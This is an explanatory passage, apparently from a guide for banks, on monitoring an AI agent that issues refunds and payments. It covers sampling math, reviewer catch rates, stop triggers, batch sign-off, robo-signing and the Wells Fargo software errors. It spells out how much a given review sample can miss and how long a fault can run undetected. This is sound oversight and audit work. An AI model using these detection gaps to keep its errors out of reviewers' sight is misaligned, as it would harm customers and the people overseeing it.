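The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, explains two kinds of sampling to its examiners in *Sampling Methodologies* (2020). In statistical sampling, examiners pick items at random and can draw conclusions about the whole group. In judgmental sampling, they pick items that they expect to have problems. In one example of judgmental sampling, examiners choose 24 of 100 commercial loans, including all four in the two riskiest categories, and find that the bank has misclassified five. They may report five out of 24, but they can't conclude that the bank has misclassified about 21% of all 100 loans.

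A random sample with no errors gives the simplest estimate. If a share *p* of refunds is wrong, then

chance that *n* random refunds are all correct = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 299, the chance is just under 5%. So if the agent got 1% or more of its refunds wrong, a clean sample of 299 would be unusual, and the bank can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To find the sample size for any other limit *p* and confidence level *C*, the OCC uses

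*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. A 5% limit needs only 59 clean cases, while 99% confidence in a 1% limit needs 459. The total number of refunds doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 cases are enough for 10,000 refunds or for 10 million. No sample can show that the error rate is zero.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the cases they read. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they find one in only 0.8 × *p* of the cases they read. A clean sample of 299 then shows that 0.8 × *p* is below 1%, so *p* is below 1.25%. To support a limit of 1% on *p*, the bank would need 373 clean cases.

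At the invented bank, 299 cases would contain about three errors, so a clean sample is unlikely. The OCC publishes upper limits for samples with errors, and dividing them by 0.8 allows for the ones reviewers miss:

| Errors found in 299 cases | Upper limit on the error rate, if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1.58% | 1.98% |
| 2 | 2.09% | 2.61% |
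| 3 | 2.57% | 3.21% |
| 5 | 3.48% | 4.35% |

Two errors in 299 cases is a rate of 0.67%, so a manager could easily report that the agent had met a 1% target. But the table shows that the true rate could be well over 2%. The manager also shouldn't discard a disappointing sample and draw another. At a true error rate of 1.25%, one sample has a 5% chance of containing no errors, but if five are drawn, there is a 23% chance that at least one will contain none.

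These limits hold only if every refund has the same chance of entering the sample and the selections and reviews are independent. A supervisor who takes the first 299 refunds of the morning may miss the overseas claims that arrive at night, and 299 refunds from one hotel chain reveal little about other merchants. Dividing by 0.8 works only if reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes this agent makes. Even a very large sample won't reveal a kind of error that reviewers can't recognise.

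Reviewers can also mark correct refunds as wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats the same problem for automated graders, which miss some failures and raise false alarms about good answers. If *f* is the share of correct cases that reviewers mark as wrong, then

share marked as wrong = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *c* is the catch rate. With a 1% error rate, an 80% catch rate and false alarms on 0.5% of correct refunds, reviewers mark 1.3% of cases as wrong. More than a third of those are correct. A second person should therefore check each apparent error before the bank counts it, which takes little time because there are so few.

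A single day's sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find two errors among 200 refunds, the true rate could be from about 0.15% to 4.5%. After 30 days they would have read 6,000 refunds and found about 48 errors, which narrows the range to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

### How long a fault runs before someone finds it

Suppose a fault starts to corrupt 50 refunds a day. Each faulty refund has a 2% chance of entering the sample, and a reviewer who sees it has an 80% chance of recognising the error. The chance of finding any one faulty refund is therefore 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%.

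On average, the bank finds its first faulty refund after 1 ÷ 0.016 = 62.5 have occurred. That takes 1.25 days at 50 faulty refunds a day, but 62.5 days at one a day. The bank may wait longer, since the chance that it has found nothing after *n* faulty refunds is 0.984<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 186.

| Faulty refunds a day | 2% sample: average time to first find | 2% sample: time to be 95% sure of a find | 10% sample: average time to first find | 10% sample: time to be 95% sure of a find |
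|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 days | 3.7 days | 6 hours | 0.7 days |
| 10 | 6.25 days | 18.6 days | 1.25 days | 3.6 days |
| 1 | 62.5 days | 186 days | 12.5 days | 36 days |

The times assume that the agent works around the clock and that a reviewer reads each sampled case immediately. The 10% sample costs $4,000 a day.

A slow fault takes longer to find than a fast one, but on average it harms no more customers. With a 2% sample, the bank issues an average of 62.5 wrong refunds before it finds the fault, or $12,500 at $200 each, whether that takes a day or two months. The bank can lower that average only by sampling a larger share or catching more of the errors it samples.

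Growth in the agent's workload therefore makes a fixed-size sample worse at finding faults, but not at estimating the error rate. If the agent starts handling 20,000 refunds a day and the bank still reviews 200, it can estimate the error rate as well as before. But each faulty refund is now half as likely to be sampled, so it takes an average of 125 faulty refunds, instead of 62.5, for the bank to find one. A bank that wants to find faults should review a percentage of the work, but a fixed number is enough if it only wants an error rate.

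The first case that reviewers find may not reveal a pattern. They already find an average of 1.6 isolated errors a day at this bank, and may mistake one more wrong refusal for another of these. If someone recognises the pattern only when reviewers find a second case with the same cause, the average number of faulty refunds before then rises to 125, and it takes 295 to be 95% certain of finding the second case.

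### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

A purely random sample can by chance contain very few of the cases that matter most. For a stratified sample, the bank divides its cases into groups and draws a set number from each. In the simplest version, each group's share of the sample matches its share of the work. For a risk-weighted sample, the bank takes more from the groups where it expects errors.

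In the earlier escalation example, risk scores divided the day's 10,000 refunds into a high-risk group of 2,000 with 80 errors and a low-risk group of 8,000 with 20. Suppose the bank escalates none of these refunds, and reviewers read 100 from each group as its daily sample of 200. Over 20 days, they would find about 64 errors among the 2,000 high-risk refunds they read and about four among the 2,000 low-risk ones.

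The bank can't simply add these up. Sixty-eight errors in 4,000 cases is 1.7%, but the true rate is 1%. The sample contains far too many high-risk refunds, so the bank has to weight each find by the number of refunds it represents:

- Reviewers read one in 20 of the 40,000 high-risk refunds, so each error they find represents 20. That makes 64 × 20 = 1,280.
- Reviewers read one in 80 of the 160,000 low-risk refunds, so each error represents 80. That makes 4 × 80 = 320.
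- The total is 1,600. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives 2,000 errors in 200,000 refunds, or 1%.

Auditors follow the same rule. They project the errors found in each group's sample onto that group alone and then add the projections, according to *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the sampling standard of the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

Taking more high-risk cases helps up to a point:

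| Daily sample of 200 | Errors found in 20 days | Typical error in the estimated total | Faulty high-risk refunds before the first find, on average | Faulty low-risk refunds before the first find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (about 40 high-risk, 160 low-risk) | 32 | 18% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 100 high-risk, 100 low-risk | 68 | 14% | 25 | 100 |
| 190 high-risk, 10 low-risk | 122 | 32% | 13 | 1,000 |

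The equal split finds twice as many errors as a random sample and gives a slightly better estimate. A manager who counts errors found would prefer the last row, but it gives the worst estimate because each error found in the low-risk group represents 800 errors. A fault among low-risk refunds, which set off no trigger, would also corrupt about 1,000 of them before sampling found it.

A bank that doesn't yet know which groups contain the errors should start by sampling each group in proportion to its size. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes this as standard practice for monitoring software after launch, for the same reason. The paper also combines fixed groups with heavier sampling of suspicious cases within each group, and proves that under mild conditions this gives more accurate estimates than either method alone.

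Auditors can also sample by value. They select individual dollars and examine the transaction that contains each one, so a $5,000 credit is 25 times as likely to enter the sample as a $200 one. This directs work towards large overpayments. If the bank used the amount paid, the sample would miss wrongful refusals, because a refused customer is paid nothing. Refusals therefore need to be weighted by the amount the customer claimed.

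The list a bank samples from matters as much as the sampling method. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find missing entries by checking the entries that exist. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor would start from shipping documents. A bank should likewise sample from the claims customers sent in, because a list of posted credits leaves out refused claims and any refunds the agent approved but never posted.

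### What to do after a find

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent refused a customer's claim about an overseas hotel charge as too late. The charge was dated 03/11, meaning 3 November, and the agent read it as 11 March. The bank could pay the customer and close the case, but the agent may already have refused about 60 other customers because of the same mistake.

The bank should first take the affected work away from the agent. This is usually only part of the agent's work, in this case refusing overseas claims for lateness. If the agent handles 500 overseas claims a day and the bank can't yet tell which are at risk, people could take over all 500, but that would occupy six reviewers. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examining banks' use of AI includes "kill switches for agents acting incorrectly" among its themes, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory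 Framework* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

The bank needs to decide in advance what triggers a stop, and a simple count of errors is a poor trigger. If the invented bank stopped its agent whenever reviewers found six errors in a day, chance alone would trigger a stop about twice a year. Yet with the date fault running, the count would reach six on only about 4% of days, so the fault would typically continue for four weeks. A better rule is to stop the affected work after reviewers find two errors with the same cause, which takes 2.5 days on average, or one error whose cause would clearly repeat. This rule requires reviewers to record the cause of each error.

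When a sample turns up a mistake, the bank should find the cause and widen the sample before treating the mistake as a one-off. Under the FRC's standard, auditors must investigate the cause of every error they find. They may treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't affect other items. A bank isn't bound by this rule when it checks its own agent, but the rule suits software well because software often repeats its mistakes.

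The next sample should come from the group under suspicion. In one OCC example, examiners check 31 loans from three sales channels and find two errors, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. They might then draw a new sample from that channel alone. If one in ten overseas claims has the date fault, checking 29 at random gives the bank a 95% chance of finding at least one more example, provided that reviewers now recognise the fault every time. The bank should leave these results out of its overall error rate, or weight them, because they over-represent a group already suspected of errors.

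Sometimes a few cases are enough to show what is causing errors. The OCC lets its examiners stop a sample early when management confirms the errors and identifies the practice that caused them. The examiners can't use the unfinished sample to estimate an error rate. They also don't normally work out how far the problem extends, which the OCC considers the bank's job.

Once the bank knows the cause of an error, it can stop sampling and search its records for every case with the same cause. For the date fault, it would list the overseas claims that the agent refused as late for charges made between the 1st and the 12th of a month. Later dates, such as 25/11, can't be misread this way because there is no 25th month. The search should start from the last change to the agent or the claim form before the first known error, and the bank should also check some older cases in case the fault began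 earlier.

To correct the errors, the bank pays the affected customers, with any interest or fees it owes, and sends new letters. When an error may have harmed consumers, the OCC asks its examiners to consider whether the bank should do a lookback review, a search of past cases to find and compensate everyone affected. Before the agent gets the work back, the bank should run the repaired version on the cases the agent got wrong. People could then approve its first few hundred overseas decisions before they take effect. If those decisions amount to a random sample and reviewers find no errors in 373 of them, the bank can again be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, assuming reviewers still catch 80% of errors.

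### Large losses and actions the bank can't undo

Sampling works badly for rare mistakes. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 large transfers a day and sends $1 million to the wrong account once in every 100,000 transfers, or about once every 100 days. If reviewers check 2% of transfers and catch 80% of the mistakes among them, the bank would find its first mistake after an average of 62.5 had occurred. That would take about 17 years, and $62.5 million would have gone to the wrong accounts. In practice, someone would complain long before then, so the sample would add almost nothing.

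Sampling can also miss rare failures in research on language models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), directly sampling a model's outputs found no failures for most of the failure rates studied. The paper's method used the same number of labelled outputs, but sampled them from a version of the model that fails more often, then estimated the original model's failure rates from the results. A bank can't do this with last month's payments, but it could try something similar in a test environment.

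The PCAOB tells auditors to set some items apart from the sample and examine all of them, particularly items where a single error could exceed what the auditor can tolerate. This is another reason for a bank to approve each large transfer before sending it. Citigroup noticed its Revlon overpayment the next day, sooner than most sampling would have found it, but the dispute still went to court.

### Backlogs and incomplete logs

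Sampled cases are easy to postpone because no customer is waiting for the result. Reviewing a daily sample of 200 refunds takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, but two reviewers working eight hours each can finish only 192. They would fall behind by eight cases a day and be a full day late after 25 days. If the backlog reaches ten days, the average time to find the date fault rises from 1.25 days to 11.25, and the fault corrupts another 500 refunds.

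If reviewers fall behind, the bank can discard waiting cases at random, which leaves a smaller but still fair sample. It shouldn't let reviewers choose which cases to skip, because they will probably skip the long and confusing ones, where errors are more likely. Reading the newest cases first also helps reviewers discover new faults, since an old case can't reveal a fault that began yesterday.

A reviewer also needs a record of what the agent saw and did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording an action and recording enough to reconstruct it. A log might show that the agent searched the card transactions but omit the dates it searched and the results. The reviewer can then see that a search took place, but not whether it should have turned up the hotel's own refund. The paper also shows that if a log never includes a field that a rule depends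 on, such as who approved a payment, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many events it records.

Replacing cases that reviewers can't check with ones they can makes the agent look better than it is. Under both the US and UK standards, auditors testing a control normally count an item as a failure if they can't examine it. If ten of 299 sampled refunds have no usable evidence, the bank should report ten failures, not a clean sample of 289, and repair its logging. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds a legal reason to keep activity records, since a bank may need them to show whether its agent stayed within its authority.

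### When the agent changes

A sample's results apply to the agent that did the work. If the bank switches to a new model on Monday, last month's 6,000 reviewed refunds provide little evidence about Tuesday's error rate. The OCC applies the same limit in one of its examples, where examiners sample only mortgages from the past six months because the bank changed its appraisal controls at the start of that period.

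The bank therefore has to start counting again after each significant change. At 200 reviews a day, reviewers reach 299 cases for refunds as a whole in a day and a half, but uncommon types of refund can take years. If the agent handles ten disputed hotel deposits a day, a 2% sample includes one every five days and needs about four years to reach 299. Reviewing every deposit case after an update would take 30 days.

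A bank can do that only if it knows about the update. Many banks buy their agents from other companies, and one question in the OCC's November framework is whether vendors must warn a bank before changing how their AI works, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The framework also covers the weakness of one-time validation when updates, prompts or vendors can change an agent's behaviour, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

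Old records are of some use if the bank combines them with fresh reviews. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers used an automated grader to estimate an agent's quality. They first corrected the grader with up to 4,800 human labels from a separate set of cases. When they instead had people label a random 12% of the cases they were evaluating, the average error fell by about three-quarters. This suggests that a modest random sample of a new agent's work would tell a bank more about that agent than a large archive of the old agent's work.

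A new version may also do things the old one rarely did, such as splitting refunds into several postings, so past logs will contain few examples. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes running extra test cases aimed at these gaps and combining the results with the ordinary logs. A bank could run these cases in a test environment before the update goes live, so that nobody loses any money if the agent makes a mistake.

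## What does signing off a whole batch check?

A supervisor who releases 500 payments with one decision mostly checks that the file is complete. She has to open the individual payments to learn whether they are right.

### How a payroll file is built and released

Suppose a bank offers business customers an AI agent that prepares their payroll, and one customer pays 500 employees a total of $1 million a month. In the United States the file would usually go through ACH. Nacha's *ACH File Overview*, from the organization that writes the network's rules, sets out what the file must contain. The work might go like this:

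1. The agent reads the hours and salaries, works out each person's net pay, and writes an entry with a name, an account number, an amount and a trace number.
2. Software groups the entries into a batch. The opening line names the company, the purpose (such as "salary") and the date the money should arrive. Bonuses need a batch of their own, because a batch can have only one description.
3. Software adds a closing line with the number of entries, their total value and a hash total, which is a sum of identification numbers that serves only as a check. Another line gives totals for the whole file.
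4. A person releases the file.
5. The bank combines the batch with other companies' batches and sends them to the network.
6. Somebody reconciles the result, comparing the released total with the money that left the company's account and with any payments that came back.

At step 4, the releaser typically sees a summary with the company, the date, the number of payments and the total. She can tell that 500 payments worth $1 million is normal for this customer, and she may notice a wrong date. She can't see that the agent credited one employee's overtime to another unless she opens both entries and the timesheets.

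The audit manual of GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, covers whether the approval software blocks unauthorized users from approving and separates staff duties. It also mentions limits on transaction amounts. These controls stop the agent from releasing its own file and can block a salary of $200,000, but they don't check whether a salary of $2,000 should have been $1,700.

### What control totals reveal

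With a control total, somebody adds up the approved payroll, software adds up the file, and a difference between the two figures means that something has gone wrong. The figures must be calculated separately, because if the agent calculates the pay and also supplies the figure to compare it with, both can contain the same mistake. The totals in the file's closing lines are an even weaker check. Software calculates them from the entries, so they can only show that an entry changed or disappeared afterwards.

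The table applies when the bank has a correct count, money total and hash total from a separate source, and the batch has only one fault.

| Fault | Item count | Money total | Hash total | Duplicate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee is missing | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| $2,000 becomes $20,000 | Misses it | Reveals it | Misses it | Misses it |
| One employee appears twice | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
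| The whole file goes out twice | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it, if it covers earlier files |
| A payment goes to the wrong bank | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| A payment goes to the wrong account at the right bank | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| $300 of one employee's pay goes to another | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

According to Thomson Reuters' *ACH file*, the hash total adds up the receiving banks' identification numbers, not the account numbers. It therefore misses a wrong account at the right bank.

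The money total misses the last fault for a simple reason:

total paid = sum of the correct amounts + sum of the mistakes

If one employee gets $300 too much and another $300 too little, the errors cancel and the batch total is still correct. Errors always cancel when an agent divides a fixed sum and pays out all of it. Rupawalla's three business partners all received the wrong share of $40,000, but the payouts still added up to $40,000. To find a wrong split, someone has to recalculate each share from the agreement or the timesheets. For payroll, software can also compare each employee's pay with last month's and list the large changes, which narrows the search if most salaries are steady.

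For a batch of refunds, the bank should count claims instead of credits, because refused claims add nothing to the total. If it checks that every claim received is in the batch, refused or still pending, the person releasing the batch knows how many were refused and can review some of them.

### Duplicate payments and Santander

GAO expects well-designed controls to ensure that a system processes each transaction "once and only once". Software can compare new payments with recent ones and hold any that match on payee, amount and purpose. Requiring an exact match misses duplicates that differ slightly, such as one invoice entered under two spellings of a supplier's name. Loosening the match catches more of these but also holds legitimate payments, such as those for two deliveries at the same price. GAO mentions checking the underlying records for duplicates, which could reveal that a supplier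 has two entries before anyone pays it twice.

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's UK bank mistakenly paid out £130 million by repeating 75,000 payments from about 2,000 business customers, according to Harty (2021), in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*. The duplicates averaged about £1,700, and the bank said they could have included wages and payments to suppliers, RTÉ reported. The money came from Santander's own reserves, so the business customers lost nothing, but Santander had to ask the recipients and their banks, including Barclays, HSBC and NatWest, to return it. Six days later, a spokesperson told Harty that the recovery was working effectively but declined to say how much had come back.

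Santander blamed a scheduling issue, Guy reported in *UK bank mistakenly pays out $175 million on Christmas Day*. The public accounts don't explain the fault further. If the scheduler ran approved payments again, reading them more carefully before the first release would not have helped, because each had the right payee and amount. Comparing the second run with payments already sent could have stopped it.

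No AI agent took part, so the case can't show how often agents pay twice. But an agent that doesn't receive a confirmation may well try again, and the bank would need the same protection. Checking for a repeated reference number is enough if the agent resends the original file, but if it rebuilds the file with new reference numbers, the bank has to compare the payments themselves.

### Reading 20 payments out of 500

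Besides checking the totals, the releaser can read some of the payments before she decides. Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling. An inspector draws items at random from a lot and uses them to decide whether to accept or reject the whole lot. The US military used it for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by NIST, the US standards agency.

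At the invented bank's 1% error rate, a batch of 500 refunds contains five errors on average. Suppose one batch contains exactly five, and the supervisor reads 20 refunds and recognizes every error she sees. The chance that all 20 are correct is

(480 × 479 × 478 × 477 × 476) ÷ (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) = 81.5%

Each factor is the chance that one more of the five errors is among the 480 refunds she doesn't read. She therefore finds at least one error only 18.5% of the time. If she catches only 80% of the errors she reads, that falls to about 15%. Reading 20 refunds takes an hour and 40 minutes. Even a perfect reviewer would have to read 225 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five errors, which would take almost 19 hours.

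Finding no errors in a sample is weak evidence that the whole batch has none. ASTM, a standards organization, says that anyone who uses sampling inspection must be willing to accept lots that contain some faulty items. Accepting some errors may be reasonable for $200 refunds, but not for million-dollar transfers, which still need individual approval.

The bank must also decide what happens when the supervisor finds an error. She could correct that one refund and release the other 499, but any errors outside her sample would then go through. ASTM describes a stricter plan, in which inspectors check every item in a lot that fails and remove all the faulty ones. How well this works depends on how the errors are spread across batches. The next table compares two sets of ten batches. Each set has 50 errors in 5,000 refunds, and the reviewer is again assumed to be perfect.

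| | Five errors in every batch | 50 errors in one batch, none in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sample stops a batch with errors | 18.5% | 88% |
| Refunds read, on average | 1,090 | 620 |
| Errors removed, on average | 9 | 44 |

In the first case, the plan is no better than reading 1,090 refunds at random and correcting any errors, which would remove about 11. All ten batches are equally bad, so sampling can't show the supervisor which ones need more attention. In the second case, the supervisor finds the bad batch nearly nine times in ten and does the extra reading there.

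Acceptance sampling is therefore poor at catching isolated errors but fairly good at catching a systematic error that affects a large part of one batch. A bank can improve its chances of catching a systematic error by grouping similar cases. If the agent misreads dates on overseas claims, a batch of only overseas claims might contain 50 wrong refusals, while a mixed batch might contain two or three.

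Tolerating a single error in the sample makes the plan much weaker. If the supervisor stops a batch only when she finds at least two errors, she stops the batch with 50 errors 61% of the time instead of 88%.

The reviewer should draw the sample after the agent has finished the file, and nobody should be able to change the file afterwards. A digital fingerprint of the whole file will reveal a later change to how the total is split, which a control total will miss.

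### Choosing a batch size

Suppose an agent prepares 2,000 refunds of $200 evenly over an eight-hour day, and a supervisor reads 20 from each batch.

| Refunds per batch | Batches a day | Reading time a day | Average wait for the batch to fill | Money in one release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 16 | 26 hours 40 minutes | 15 minutes | $25,000 |
| 500 | 4 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour | $100,000 |
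| 2,000 | 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours | $400,000 |

Customers also wait an hour and 40 minutes longer while she reads the sample, unless colleagues split it with her. Small batches limit the damage of one bad decision, but checking batches of 20 refunds takes more than three full-time readers.

A bank with only one reader might keep the small batches and read five refunds from each, for the same total of 80 a day as with batches of 500. But more wrong refunds would go out. If a fault spoils one refund in ten, a sample of five finds it in only about 41% of batches, so on average about 18 wrong refunds go out before the supervisor stops a batch. With batches of 500 and samples of 20, about seven go out. With one daily batch and a sample of 80, almost none do, because the reader checks all 80 before the first payment. However, larger batches make customers wait longer, and a single daily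 batch has to close well before the cut-off.

A large batch also delays more people when the supervisor finds an error in the sample. If she stops 500 salaries because of five errors, 495 employees wait for payments that were correct. She can remove the suspect entries and release the rest only if she knows which ones are suspect.

The sample size can vary between batches. In a 1942 passage quoted by NIST, Harold Dodge, who helped develop acceptance sampling, wrote that inspectors should check more when what they are checking is more important, and less as quality improves. For an agent, that would mean larger samples after an update and for payments the bank can't recover, and smaller samples after a long run of batches without errors.

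### Robo-signing

In US states where a foreclosure goes through a court, a mortgage company employee swore in an affidavit that the company held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on payments. Courts routinely decided these cases on the documents alone, without a trial. After the housing crash, foreclosures rose sharply but staff didn't get more time to read the documents. They began to sign affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

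Some Wells Fargo employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, according to *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the US housing department's watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General. At that rate, they would have 48 seconds for each document in an eight-hour day. Most signers checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The same office's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) reports that a team leader at another company, Ally, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month.

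In March 2008, Wells Fargo managers cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two. Signers received documents at 9 a.m., had to return them by noon, and were encouraged by email to set aside 30 minutes for signing. They often had more than 100 to sign, which left less than 18 seconds for each. To find out how many staff she would need to do the job properly, one manager had her team read and verify the affidavits before signing. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and told her to stop.

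The inspector general's evidence on Wells Fargo comes from interviews with 22 signers and a sample of 14 loan files, too few to estimate a rate. The bank's managers and lawyers sat in on some of the interviews, which probably made the signers more guarded. But the much larger *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, also found that signers often hadn't checked the documents or didn't know the facts they swore to. It covered 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 files.

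The harm is less clear from the review. At some companies, the amounts in the affidavits differed from the companies' own records, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of the differences went against the borrower. The borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their loans, and the companies generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. Examiners did find a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or had agreed to a trial change to the loan. They had picked many files because of complaints or by judgment, so they couldn't estimate the total number of wrongful foreclosures.

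At JPMorgan Chase, auditors found documentation of the amount owed in only four of 36 cases, and three of those amounts were wrong, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. Bank of America said in October 2010 that its own review had found no problems but that it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to another review by the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012). In February 2012, five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement.

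These findings are relevant to how people sign documents, but they don't show how accurate an agent's documents would be, because people and law firms prepared the affidavits. Each affidavit had its own signature, so the companies formally had the equivalent of blocking approval, but their staff released stacks of documents unread. An agent could prepare far more than 600 documents a day, and a manager under pressure could easily respond by asking people to sign faster.

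Openly signing off a whole batch is more honest, provided the record shows what the supervisor did. If she read 20 refunds and released 500, the record should give both numbers and list the 20 she read. Batch sign-off is wrong for affidavits, because the signer swears to the facts of each case, and if she reads only 20 out of 500, she does not know the facts of the other 480.

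## Why do some automated errors surface only years later?

Approval and sampling both depend on reviewers recognising wrong decisions. If reviewers can recognise them, sampling usually finds a repeated error within days or weeks. But some errors last for years, because reviewers judge each decision by the same wrong rule that produced it, or because the customers harmed never appear among the cases they check.

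Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had several such faults in the 2010s, before banks used AI agents. They arose in ordinary software and office procedures. An agent could easily repeat them, and reviewers could miss them, because a bank that writes a wrong rule into the agent's instructions will probably write it into the reviewers' checklist too.

### Wells Fargo's calculation of attorneys' fees

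In 2009 the US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program, which paid mortgage companies to change loans so that struggling homeowners could keep their homes. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified. Its calculation included foreclosure lawyers' fees, and the program limited how much of those fees the bank could count. According to the homeowners' account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022), the software added the limit to the actual fees instead of using it as a cap. In a hypothetical case with $1,500 in fees and a $2,000 limit, the software would count $3,500.

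Wells Fargo said it never charged borrowers the miscalculated fees, according to HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*. But the higher figure made some homeowners fail the test for a mortgage modification when they should have passed. The bank refused a trial modification to Alicia Hernandez, who owned a condominium in New Jersey, and foreclosed in 2015. Three years later, it blamed a miscalculation in a letter to her and enclosed a check for about $15,000.

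The *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, gives the fullest timeline, dating the error from at least 2011 to April 2018. Wells Fargo noticed the error in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it did not affect anyone's chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, but found in March 2018 that the correction hadn't worked. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

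After Wells Fargo disclosed the error, the number of known victims kept rising:

| Date | Borrowers identified |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | About 625 wrongful refusals, about 400 of which ended in foreclosure |
| November 2018 | About 870 wrongful refusals, about 545 of which ended in foreclosure |
| Late 2020 | 741 more borrowers whose homes the bank had sold in foreclosure |
| October 2020 to March 2021 | More than 1,000 other borrowers, whose homes the bank had not sold in foreclosure |
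| December 2022 | About 3,200 accounts in total |

Fortune (2018) and Gibbs Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019) report the 2018 figures from the bank's own filings. The borrowers identified in 2020 and 2021 appear in court papers, including *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021). The first court settlement covered 505 people who had lost their homes. The 741 found later bring the total to 1,246, more than twice the bank's second estimate.

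The cost rose too. In 2018 Wells Fargo set aside $8 million, or $12,800 for each of the 625 customers it then knew about. In 2022 the CFPB put the compensation at about $77.2 million, an average of roughly $24,000 an account. Homeowners' lawsuits led to settlements of $18.5 million, $21.9 million and $12 million, but these amounts may overlap with the CFPB's figure.

It is harder to say how many people lost their homes because of the error. The bank said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the miscalculation and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). Some borrowers would probably have lost their homes even with lower payments. But the CFPB included wrongful foreclosures among the outcomes the bank was paying compensation for.

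### Why didn't the bank's checks stop it?

Regulators had already told Wells Fargo to check this kind of work. In 2011 the OCC found problems in the bank's foreclosures, and the bank agreed to a plan to ensure it followed the modification program's rules. In 2015 the OCC found that the bank had not met its obligations. In 2016 it found a separate software error that had miscalculated escrow, the money borrowers pay in advance for taxes and insurance. The error affected 76,720 accounts and caused about 184 wrongful refusals. Wells Fargo agreed to pay a $70 million penalty, and the OCC ended its order in May 2016, almost two years before the fee error stopped.

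The reasons for the delay are less certain than the dates. Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* quotes the bank's filing as saying that an internal review identified the error, but that doesn't explain what prompted the review. In their complaint, the homeowners' lawyers alleged that the bank failed to test its software as it had promised in 2011, chose not to use a free government tool for checking eligibility, and kept the error from the OCC, probably to avoid a larger penalty. The parties settled, so these claims were never tested at trial. The complaint also dates the discovery to October 2015, about two years later than the CFPB does.

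It is also unclear how the 2013 review reached the wrong conclusion. One plausible explanation is that the inflated fee changed the decision only for borrowers close to the limit. Suppose it changed one decision in 50. A reviewer who recalculated 20 cases might find the wrong fee in all of them, but there is a 67% chance that all 20 decisions would still be right (0.98<sup>20</sup>). She could then honestly report that the error was harmless. To find the wrong decisions, she would have to recalculate every refusal, or at least all those near the limit.

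Managers also had little chance of noticing a sudden change in the refusal rate. According to the bank, the error began in March 2010, soon after the program started, so they had almost no earlier period with a correct rate for comparison.

### Customers missing from the list

From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as dead. The bank was offering some customers loan modifications without an application, but it never assessed whether these 190 were eligible. It later paid them about $2.4 million, or roughly $12,600 each. The CFPB's order does not say how the bank found the mistake.

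A reviewer who sampled the bank's decisions could not have found these borrowers, because the bank had made no decisions about them. She would have had to start from a list of everyone behind on their payments and ask why some had no decision.

A coding error at Commonwealth Bank of Australia caused a similar gap. Its deposit machines went on accepting cash, but the bank filed more than 53,000 transaction reports late. A daily comparison of the number of deposits that needed a report with the number of reports filed could have revealed the missing ones, whereas reading the filed reports would not have. An AI agent can create the same kind of gap if it records a refund claim as a general enquiry, because the claim will never appear on the list of refund decisions.

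### Decisions that followed the wrong rule

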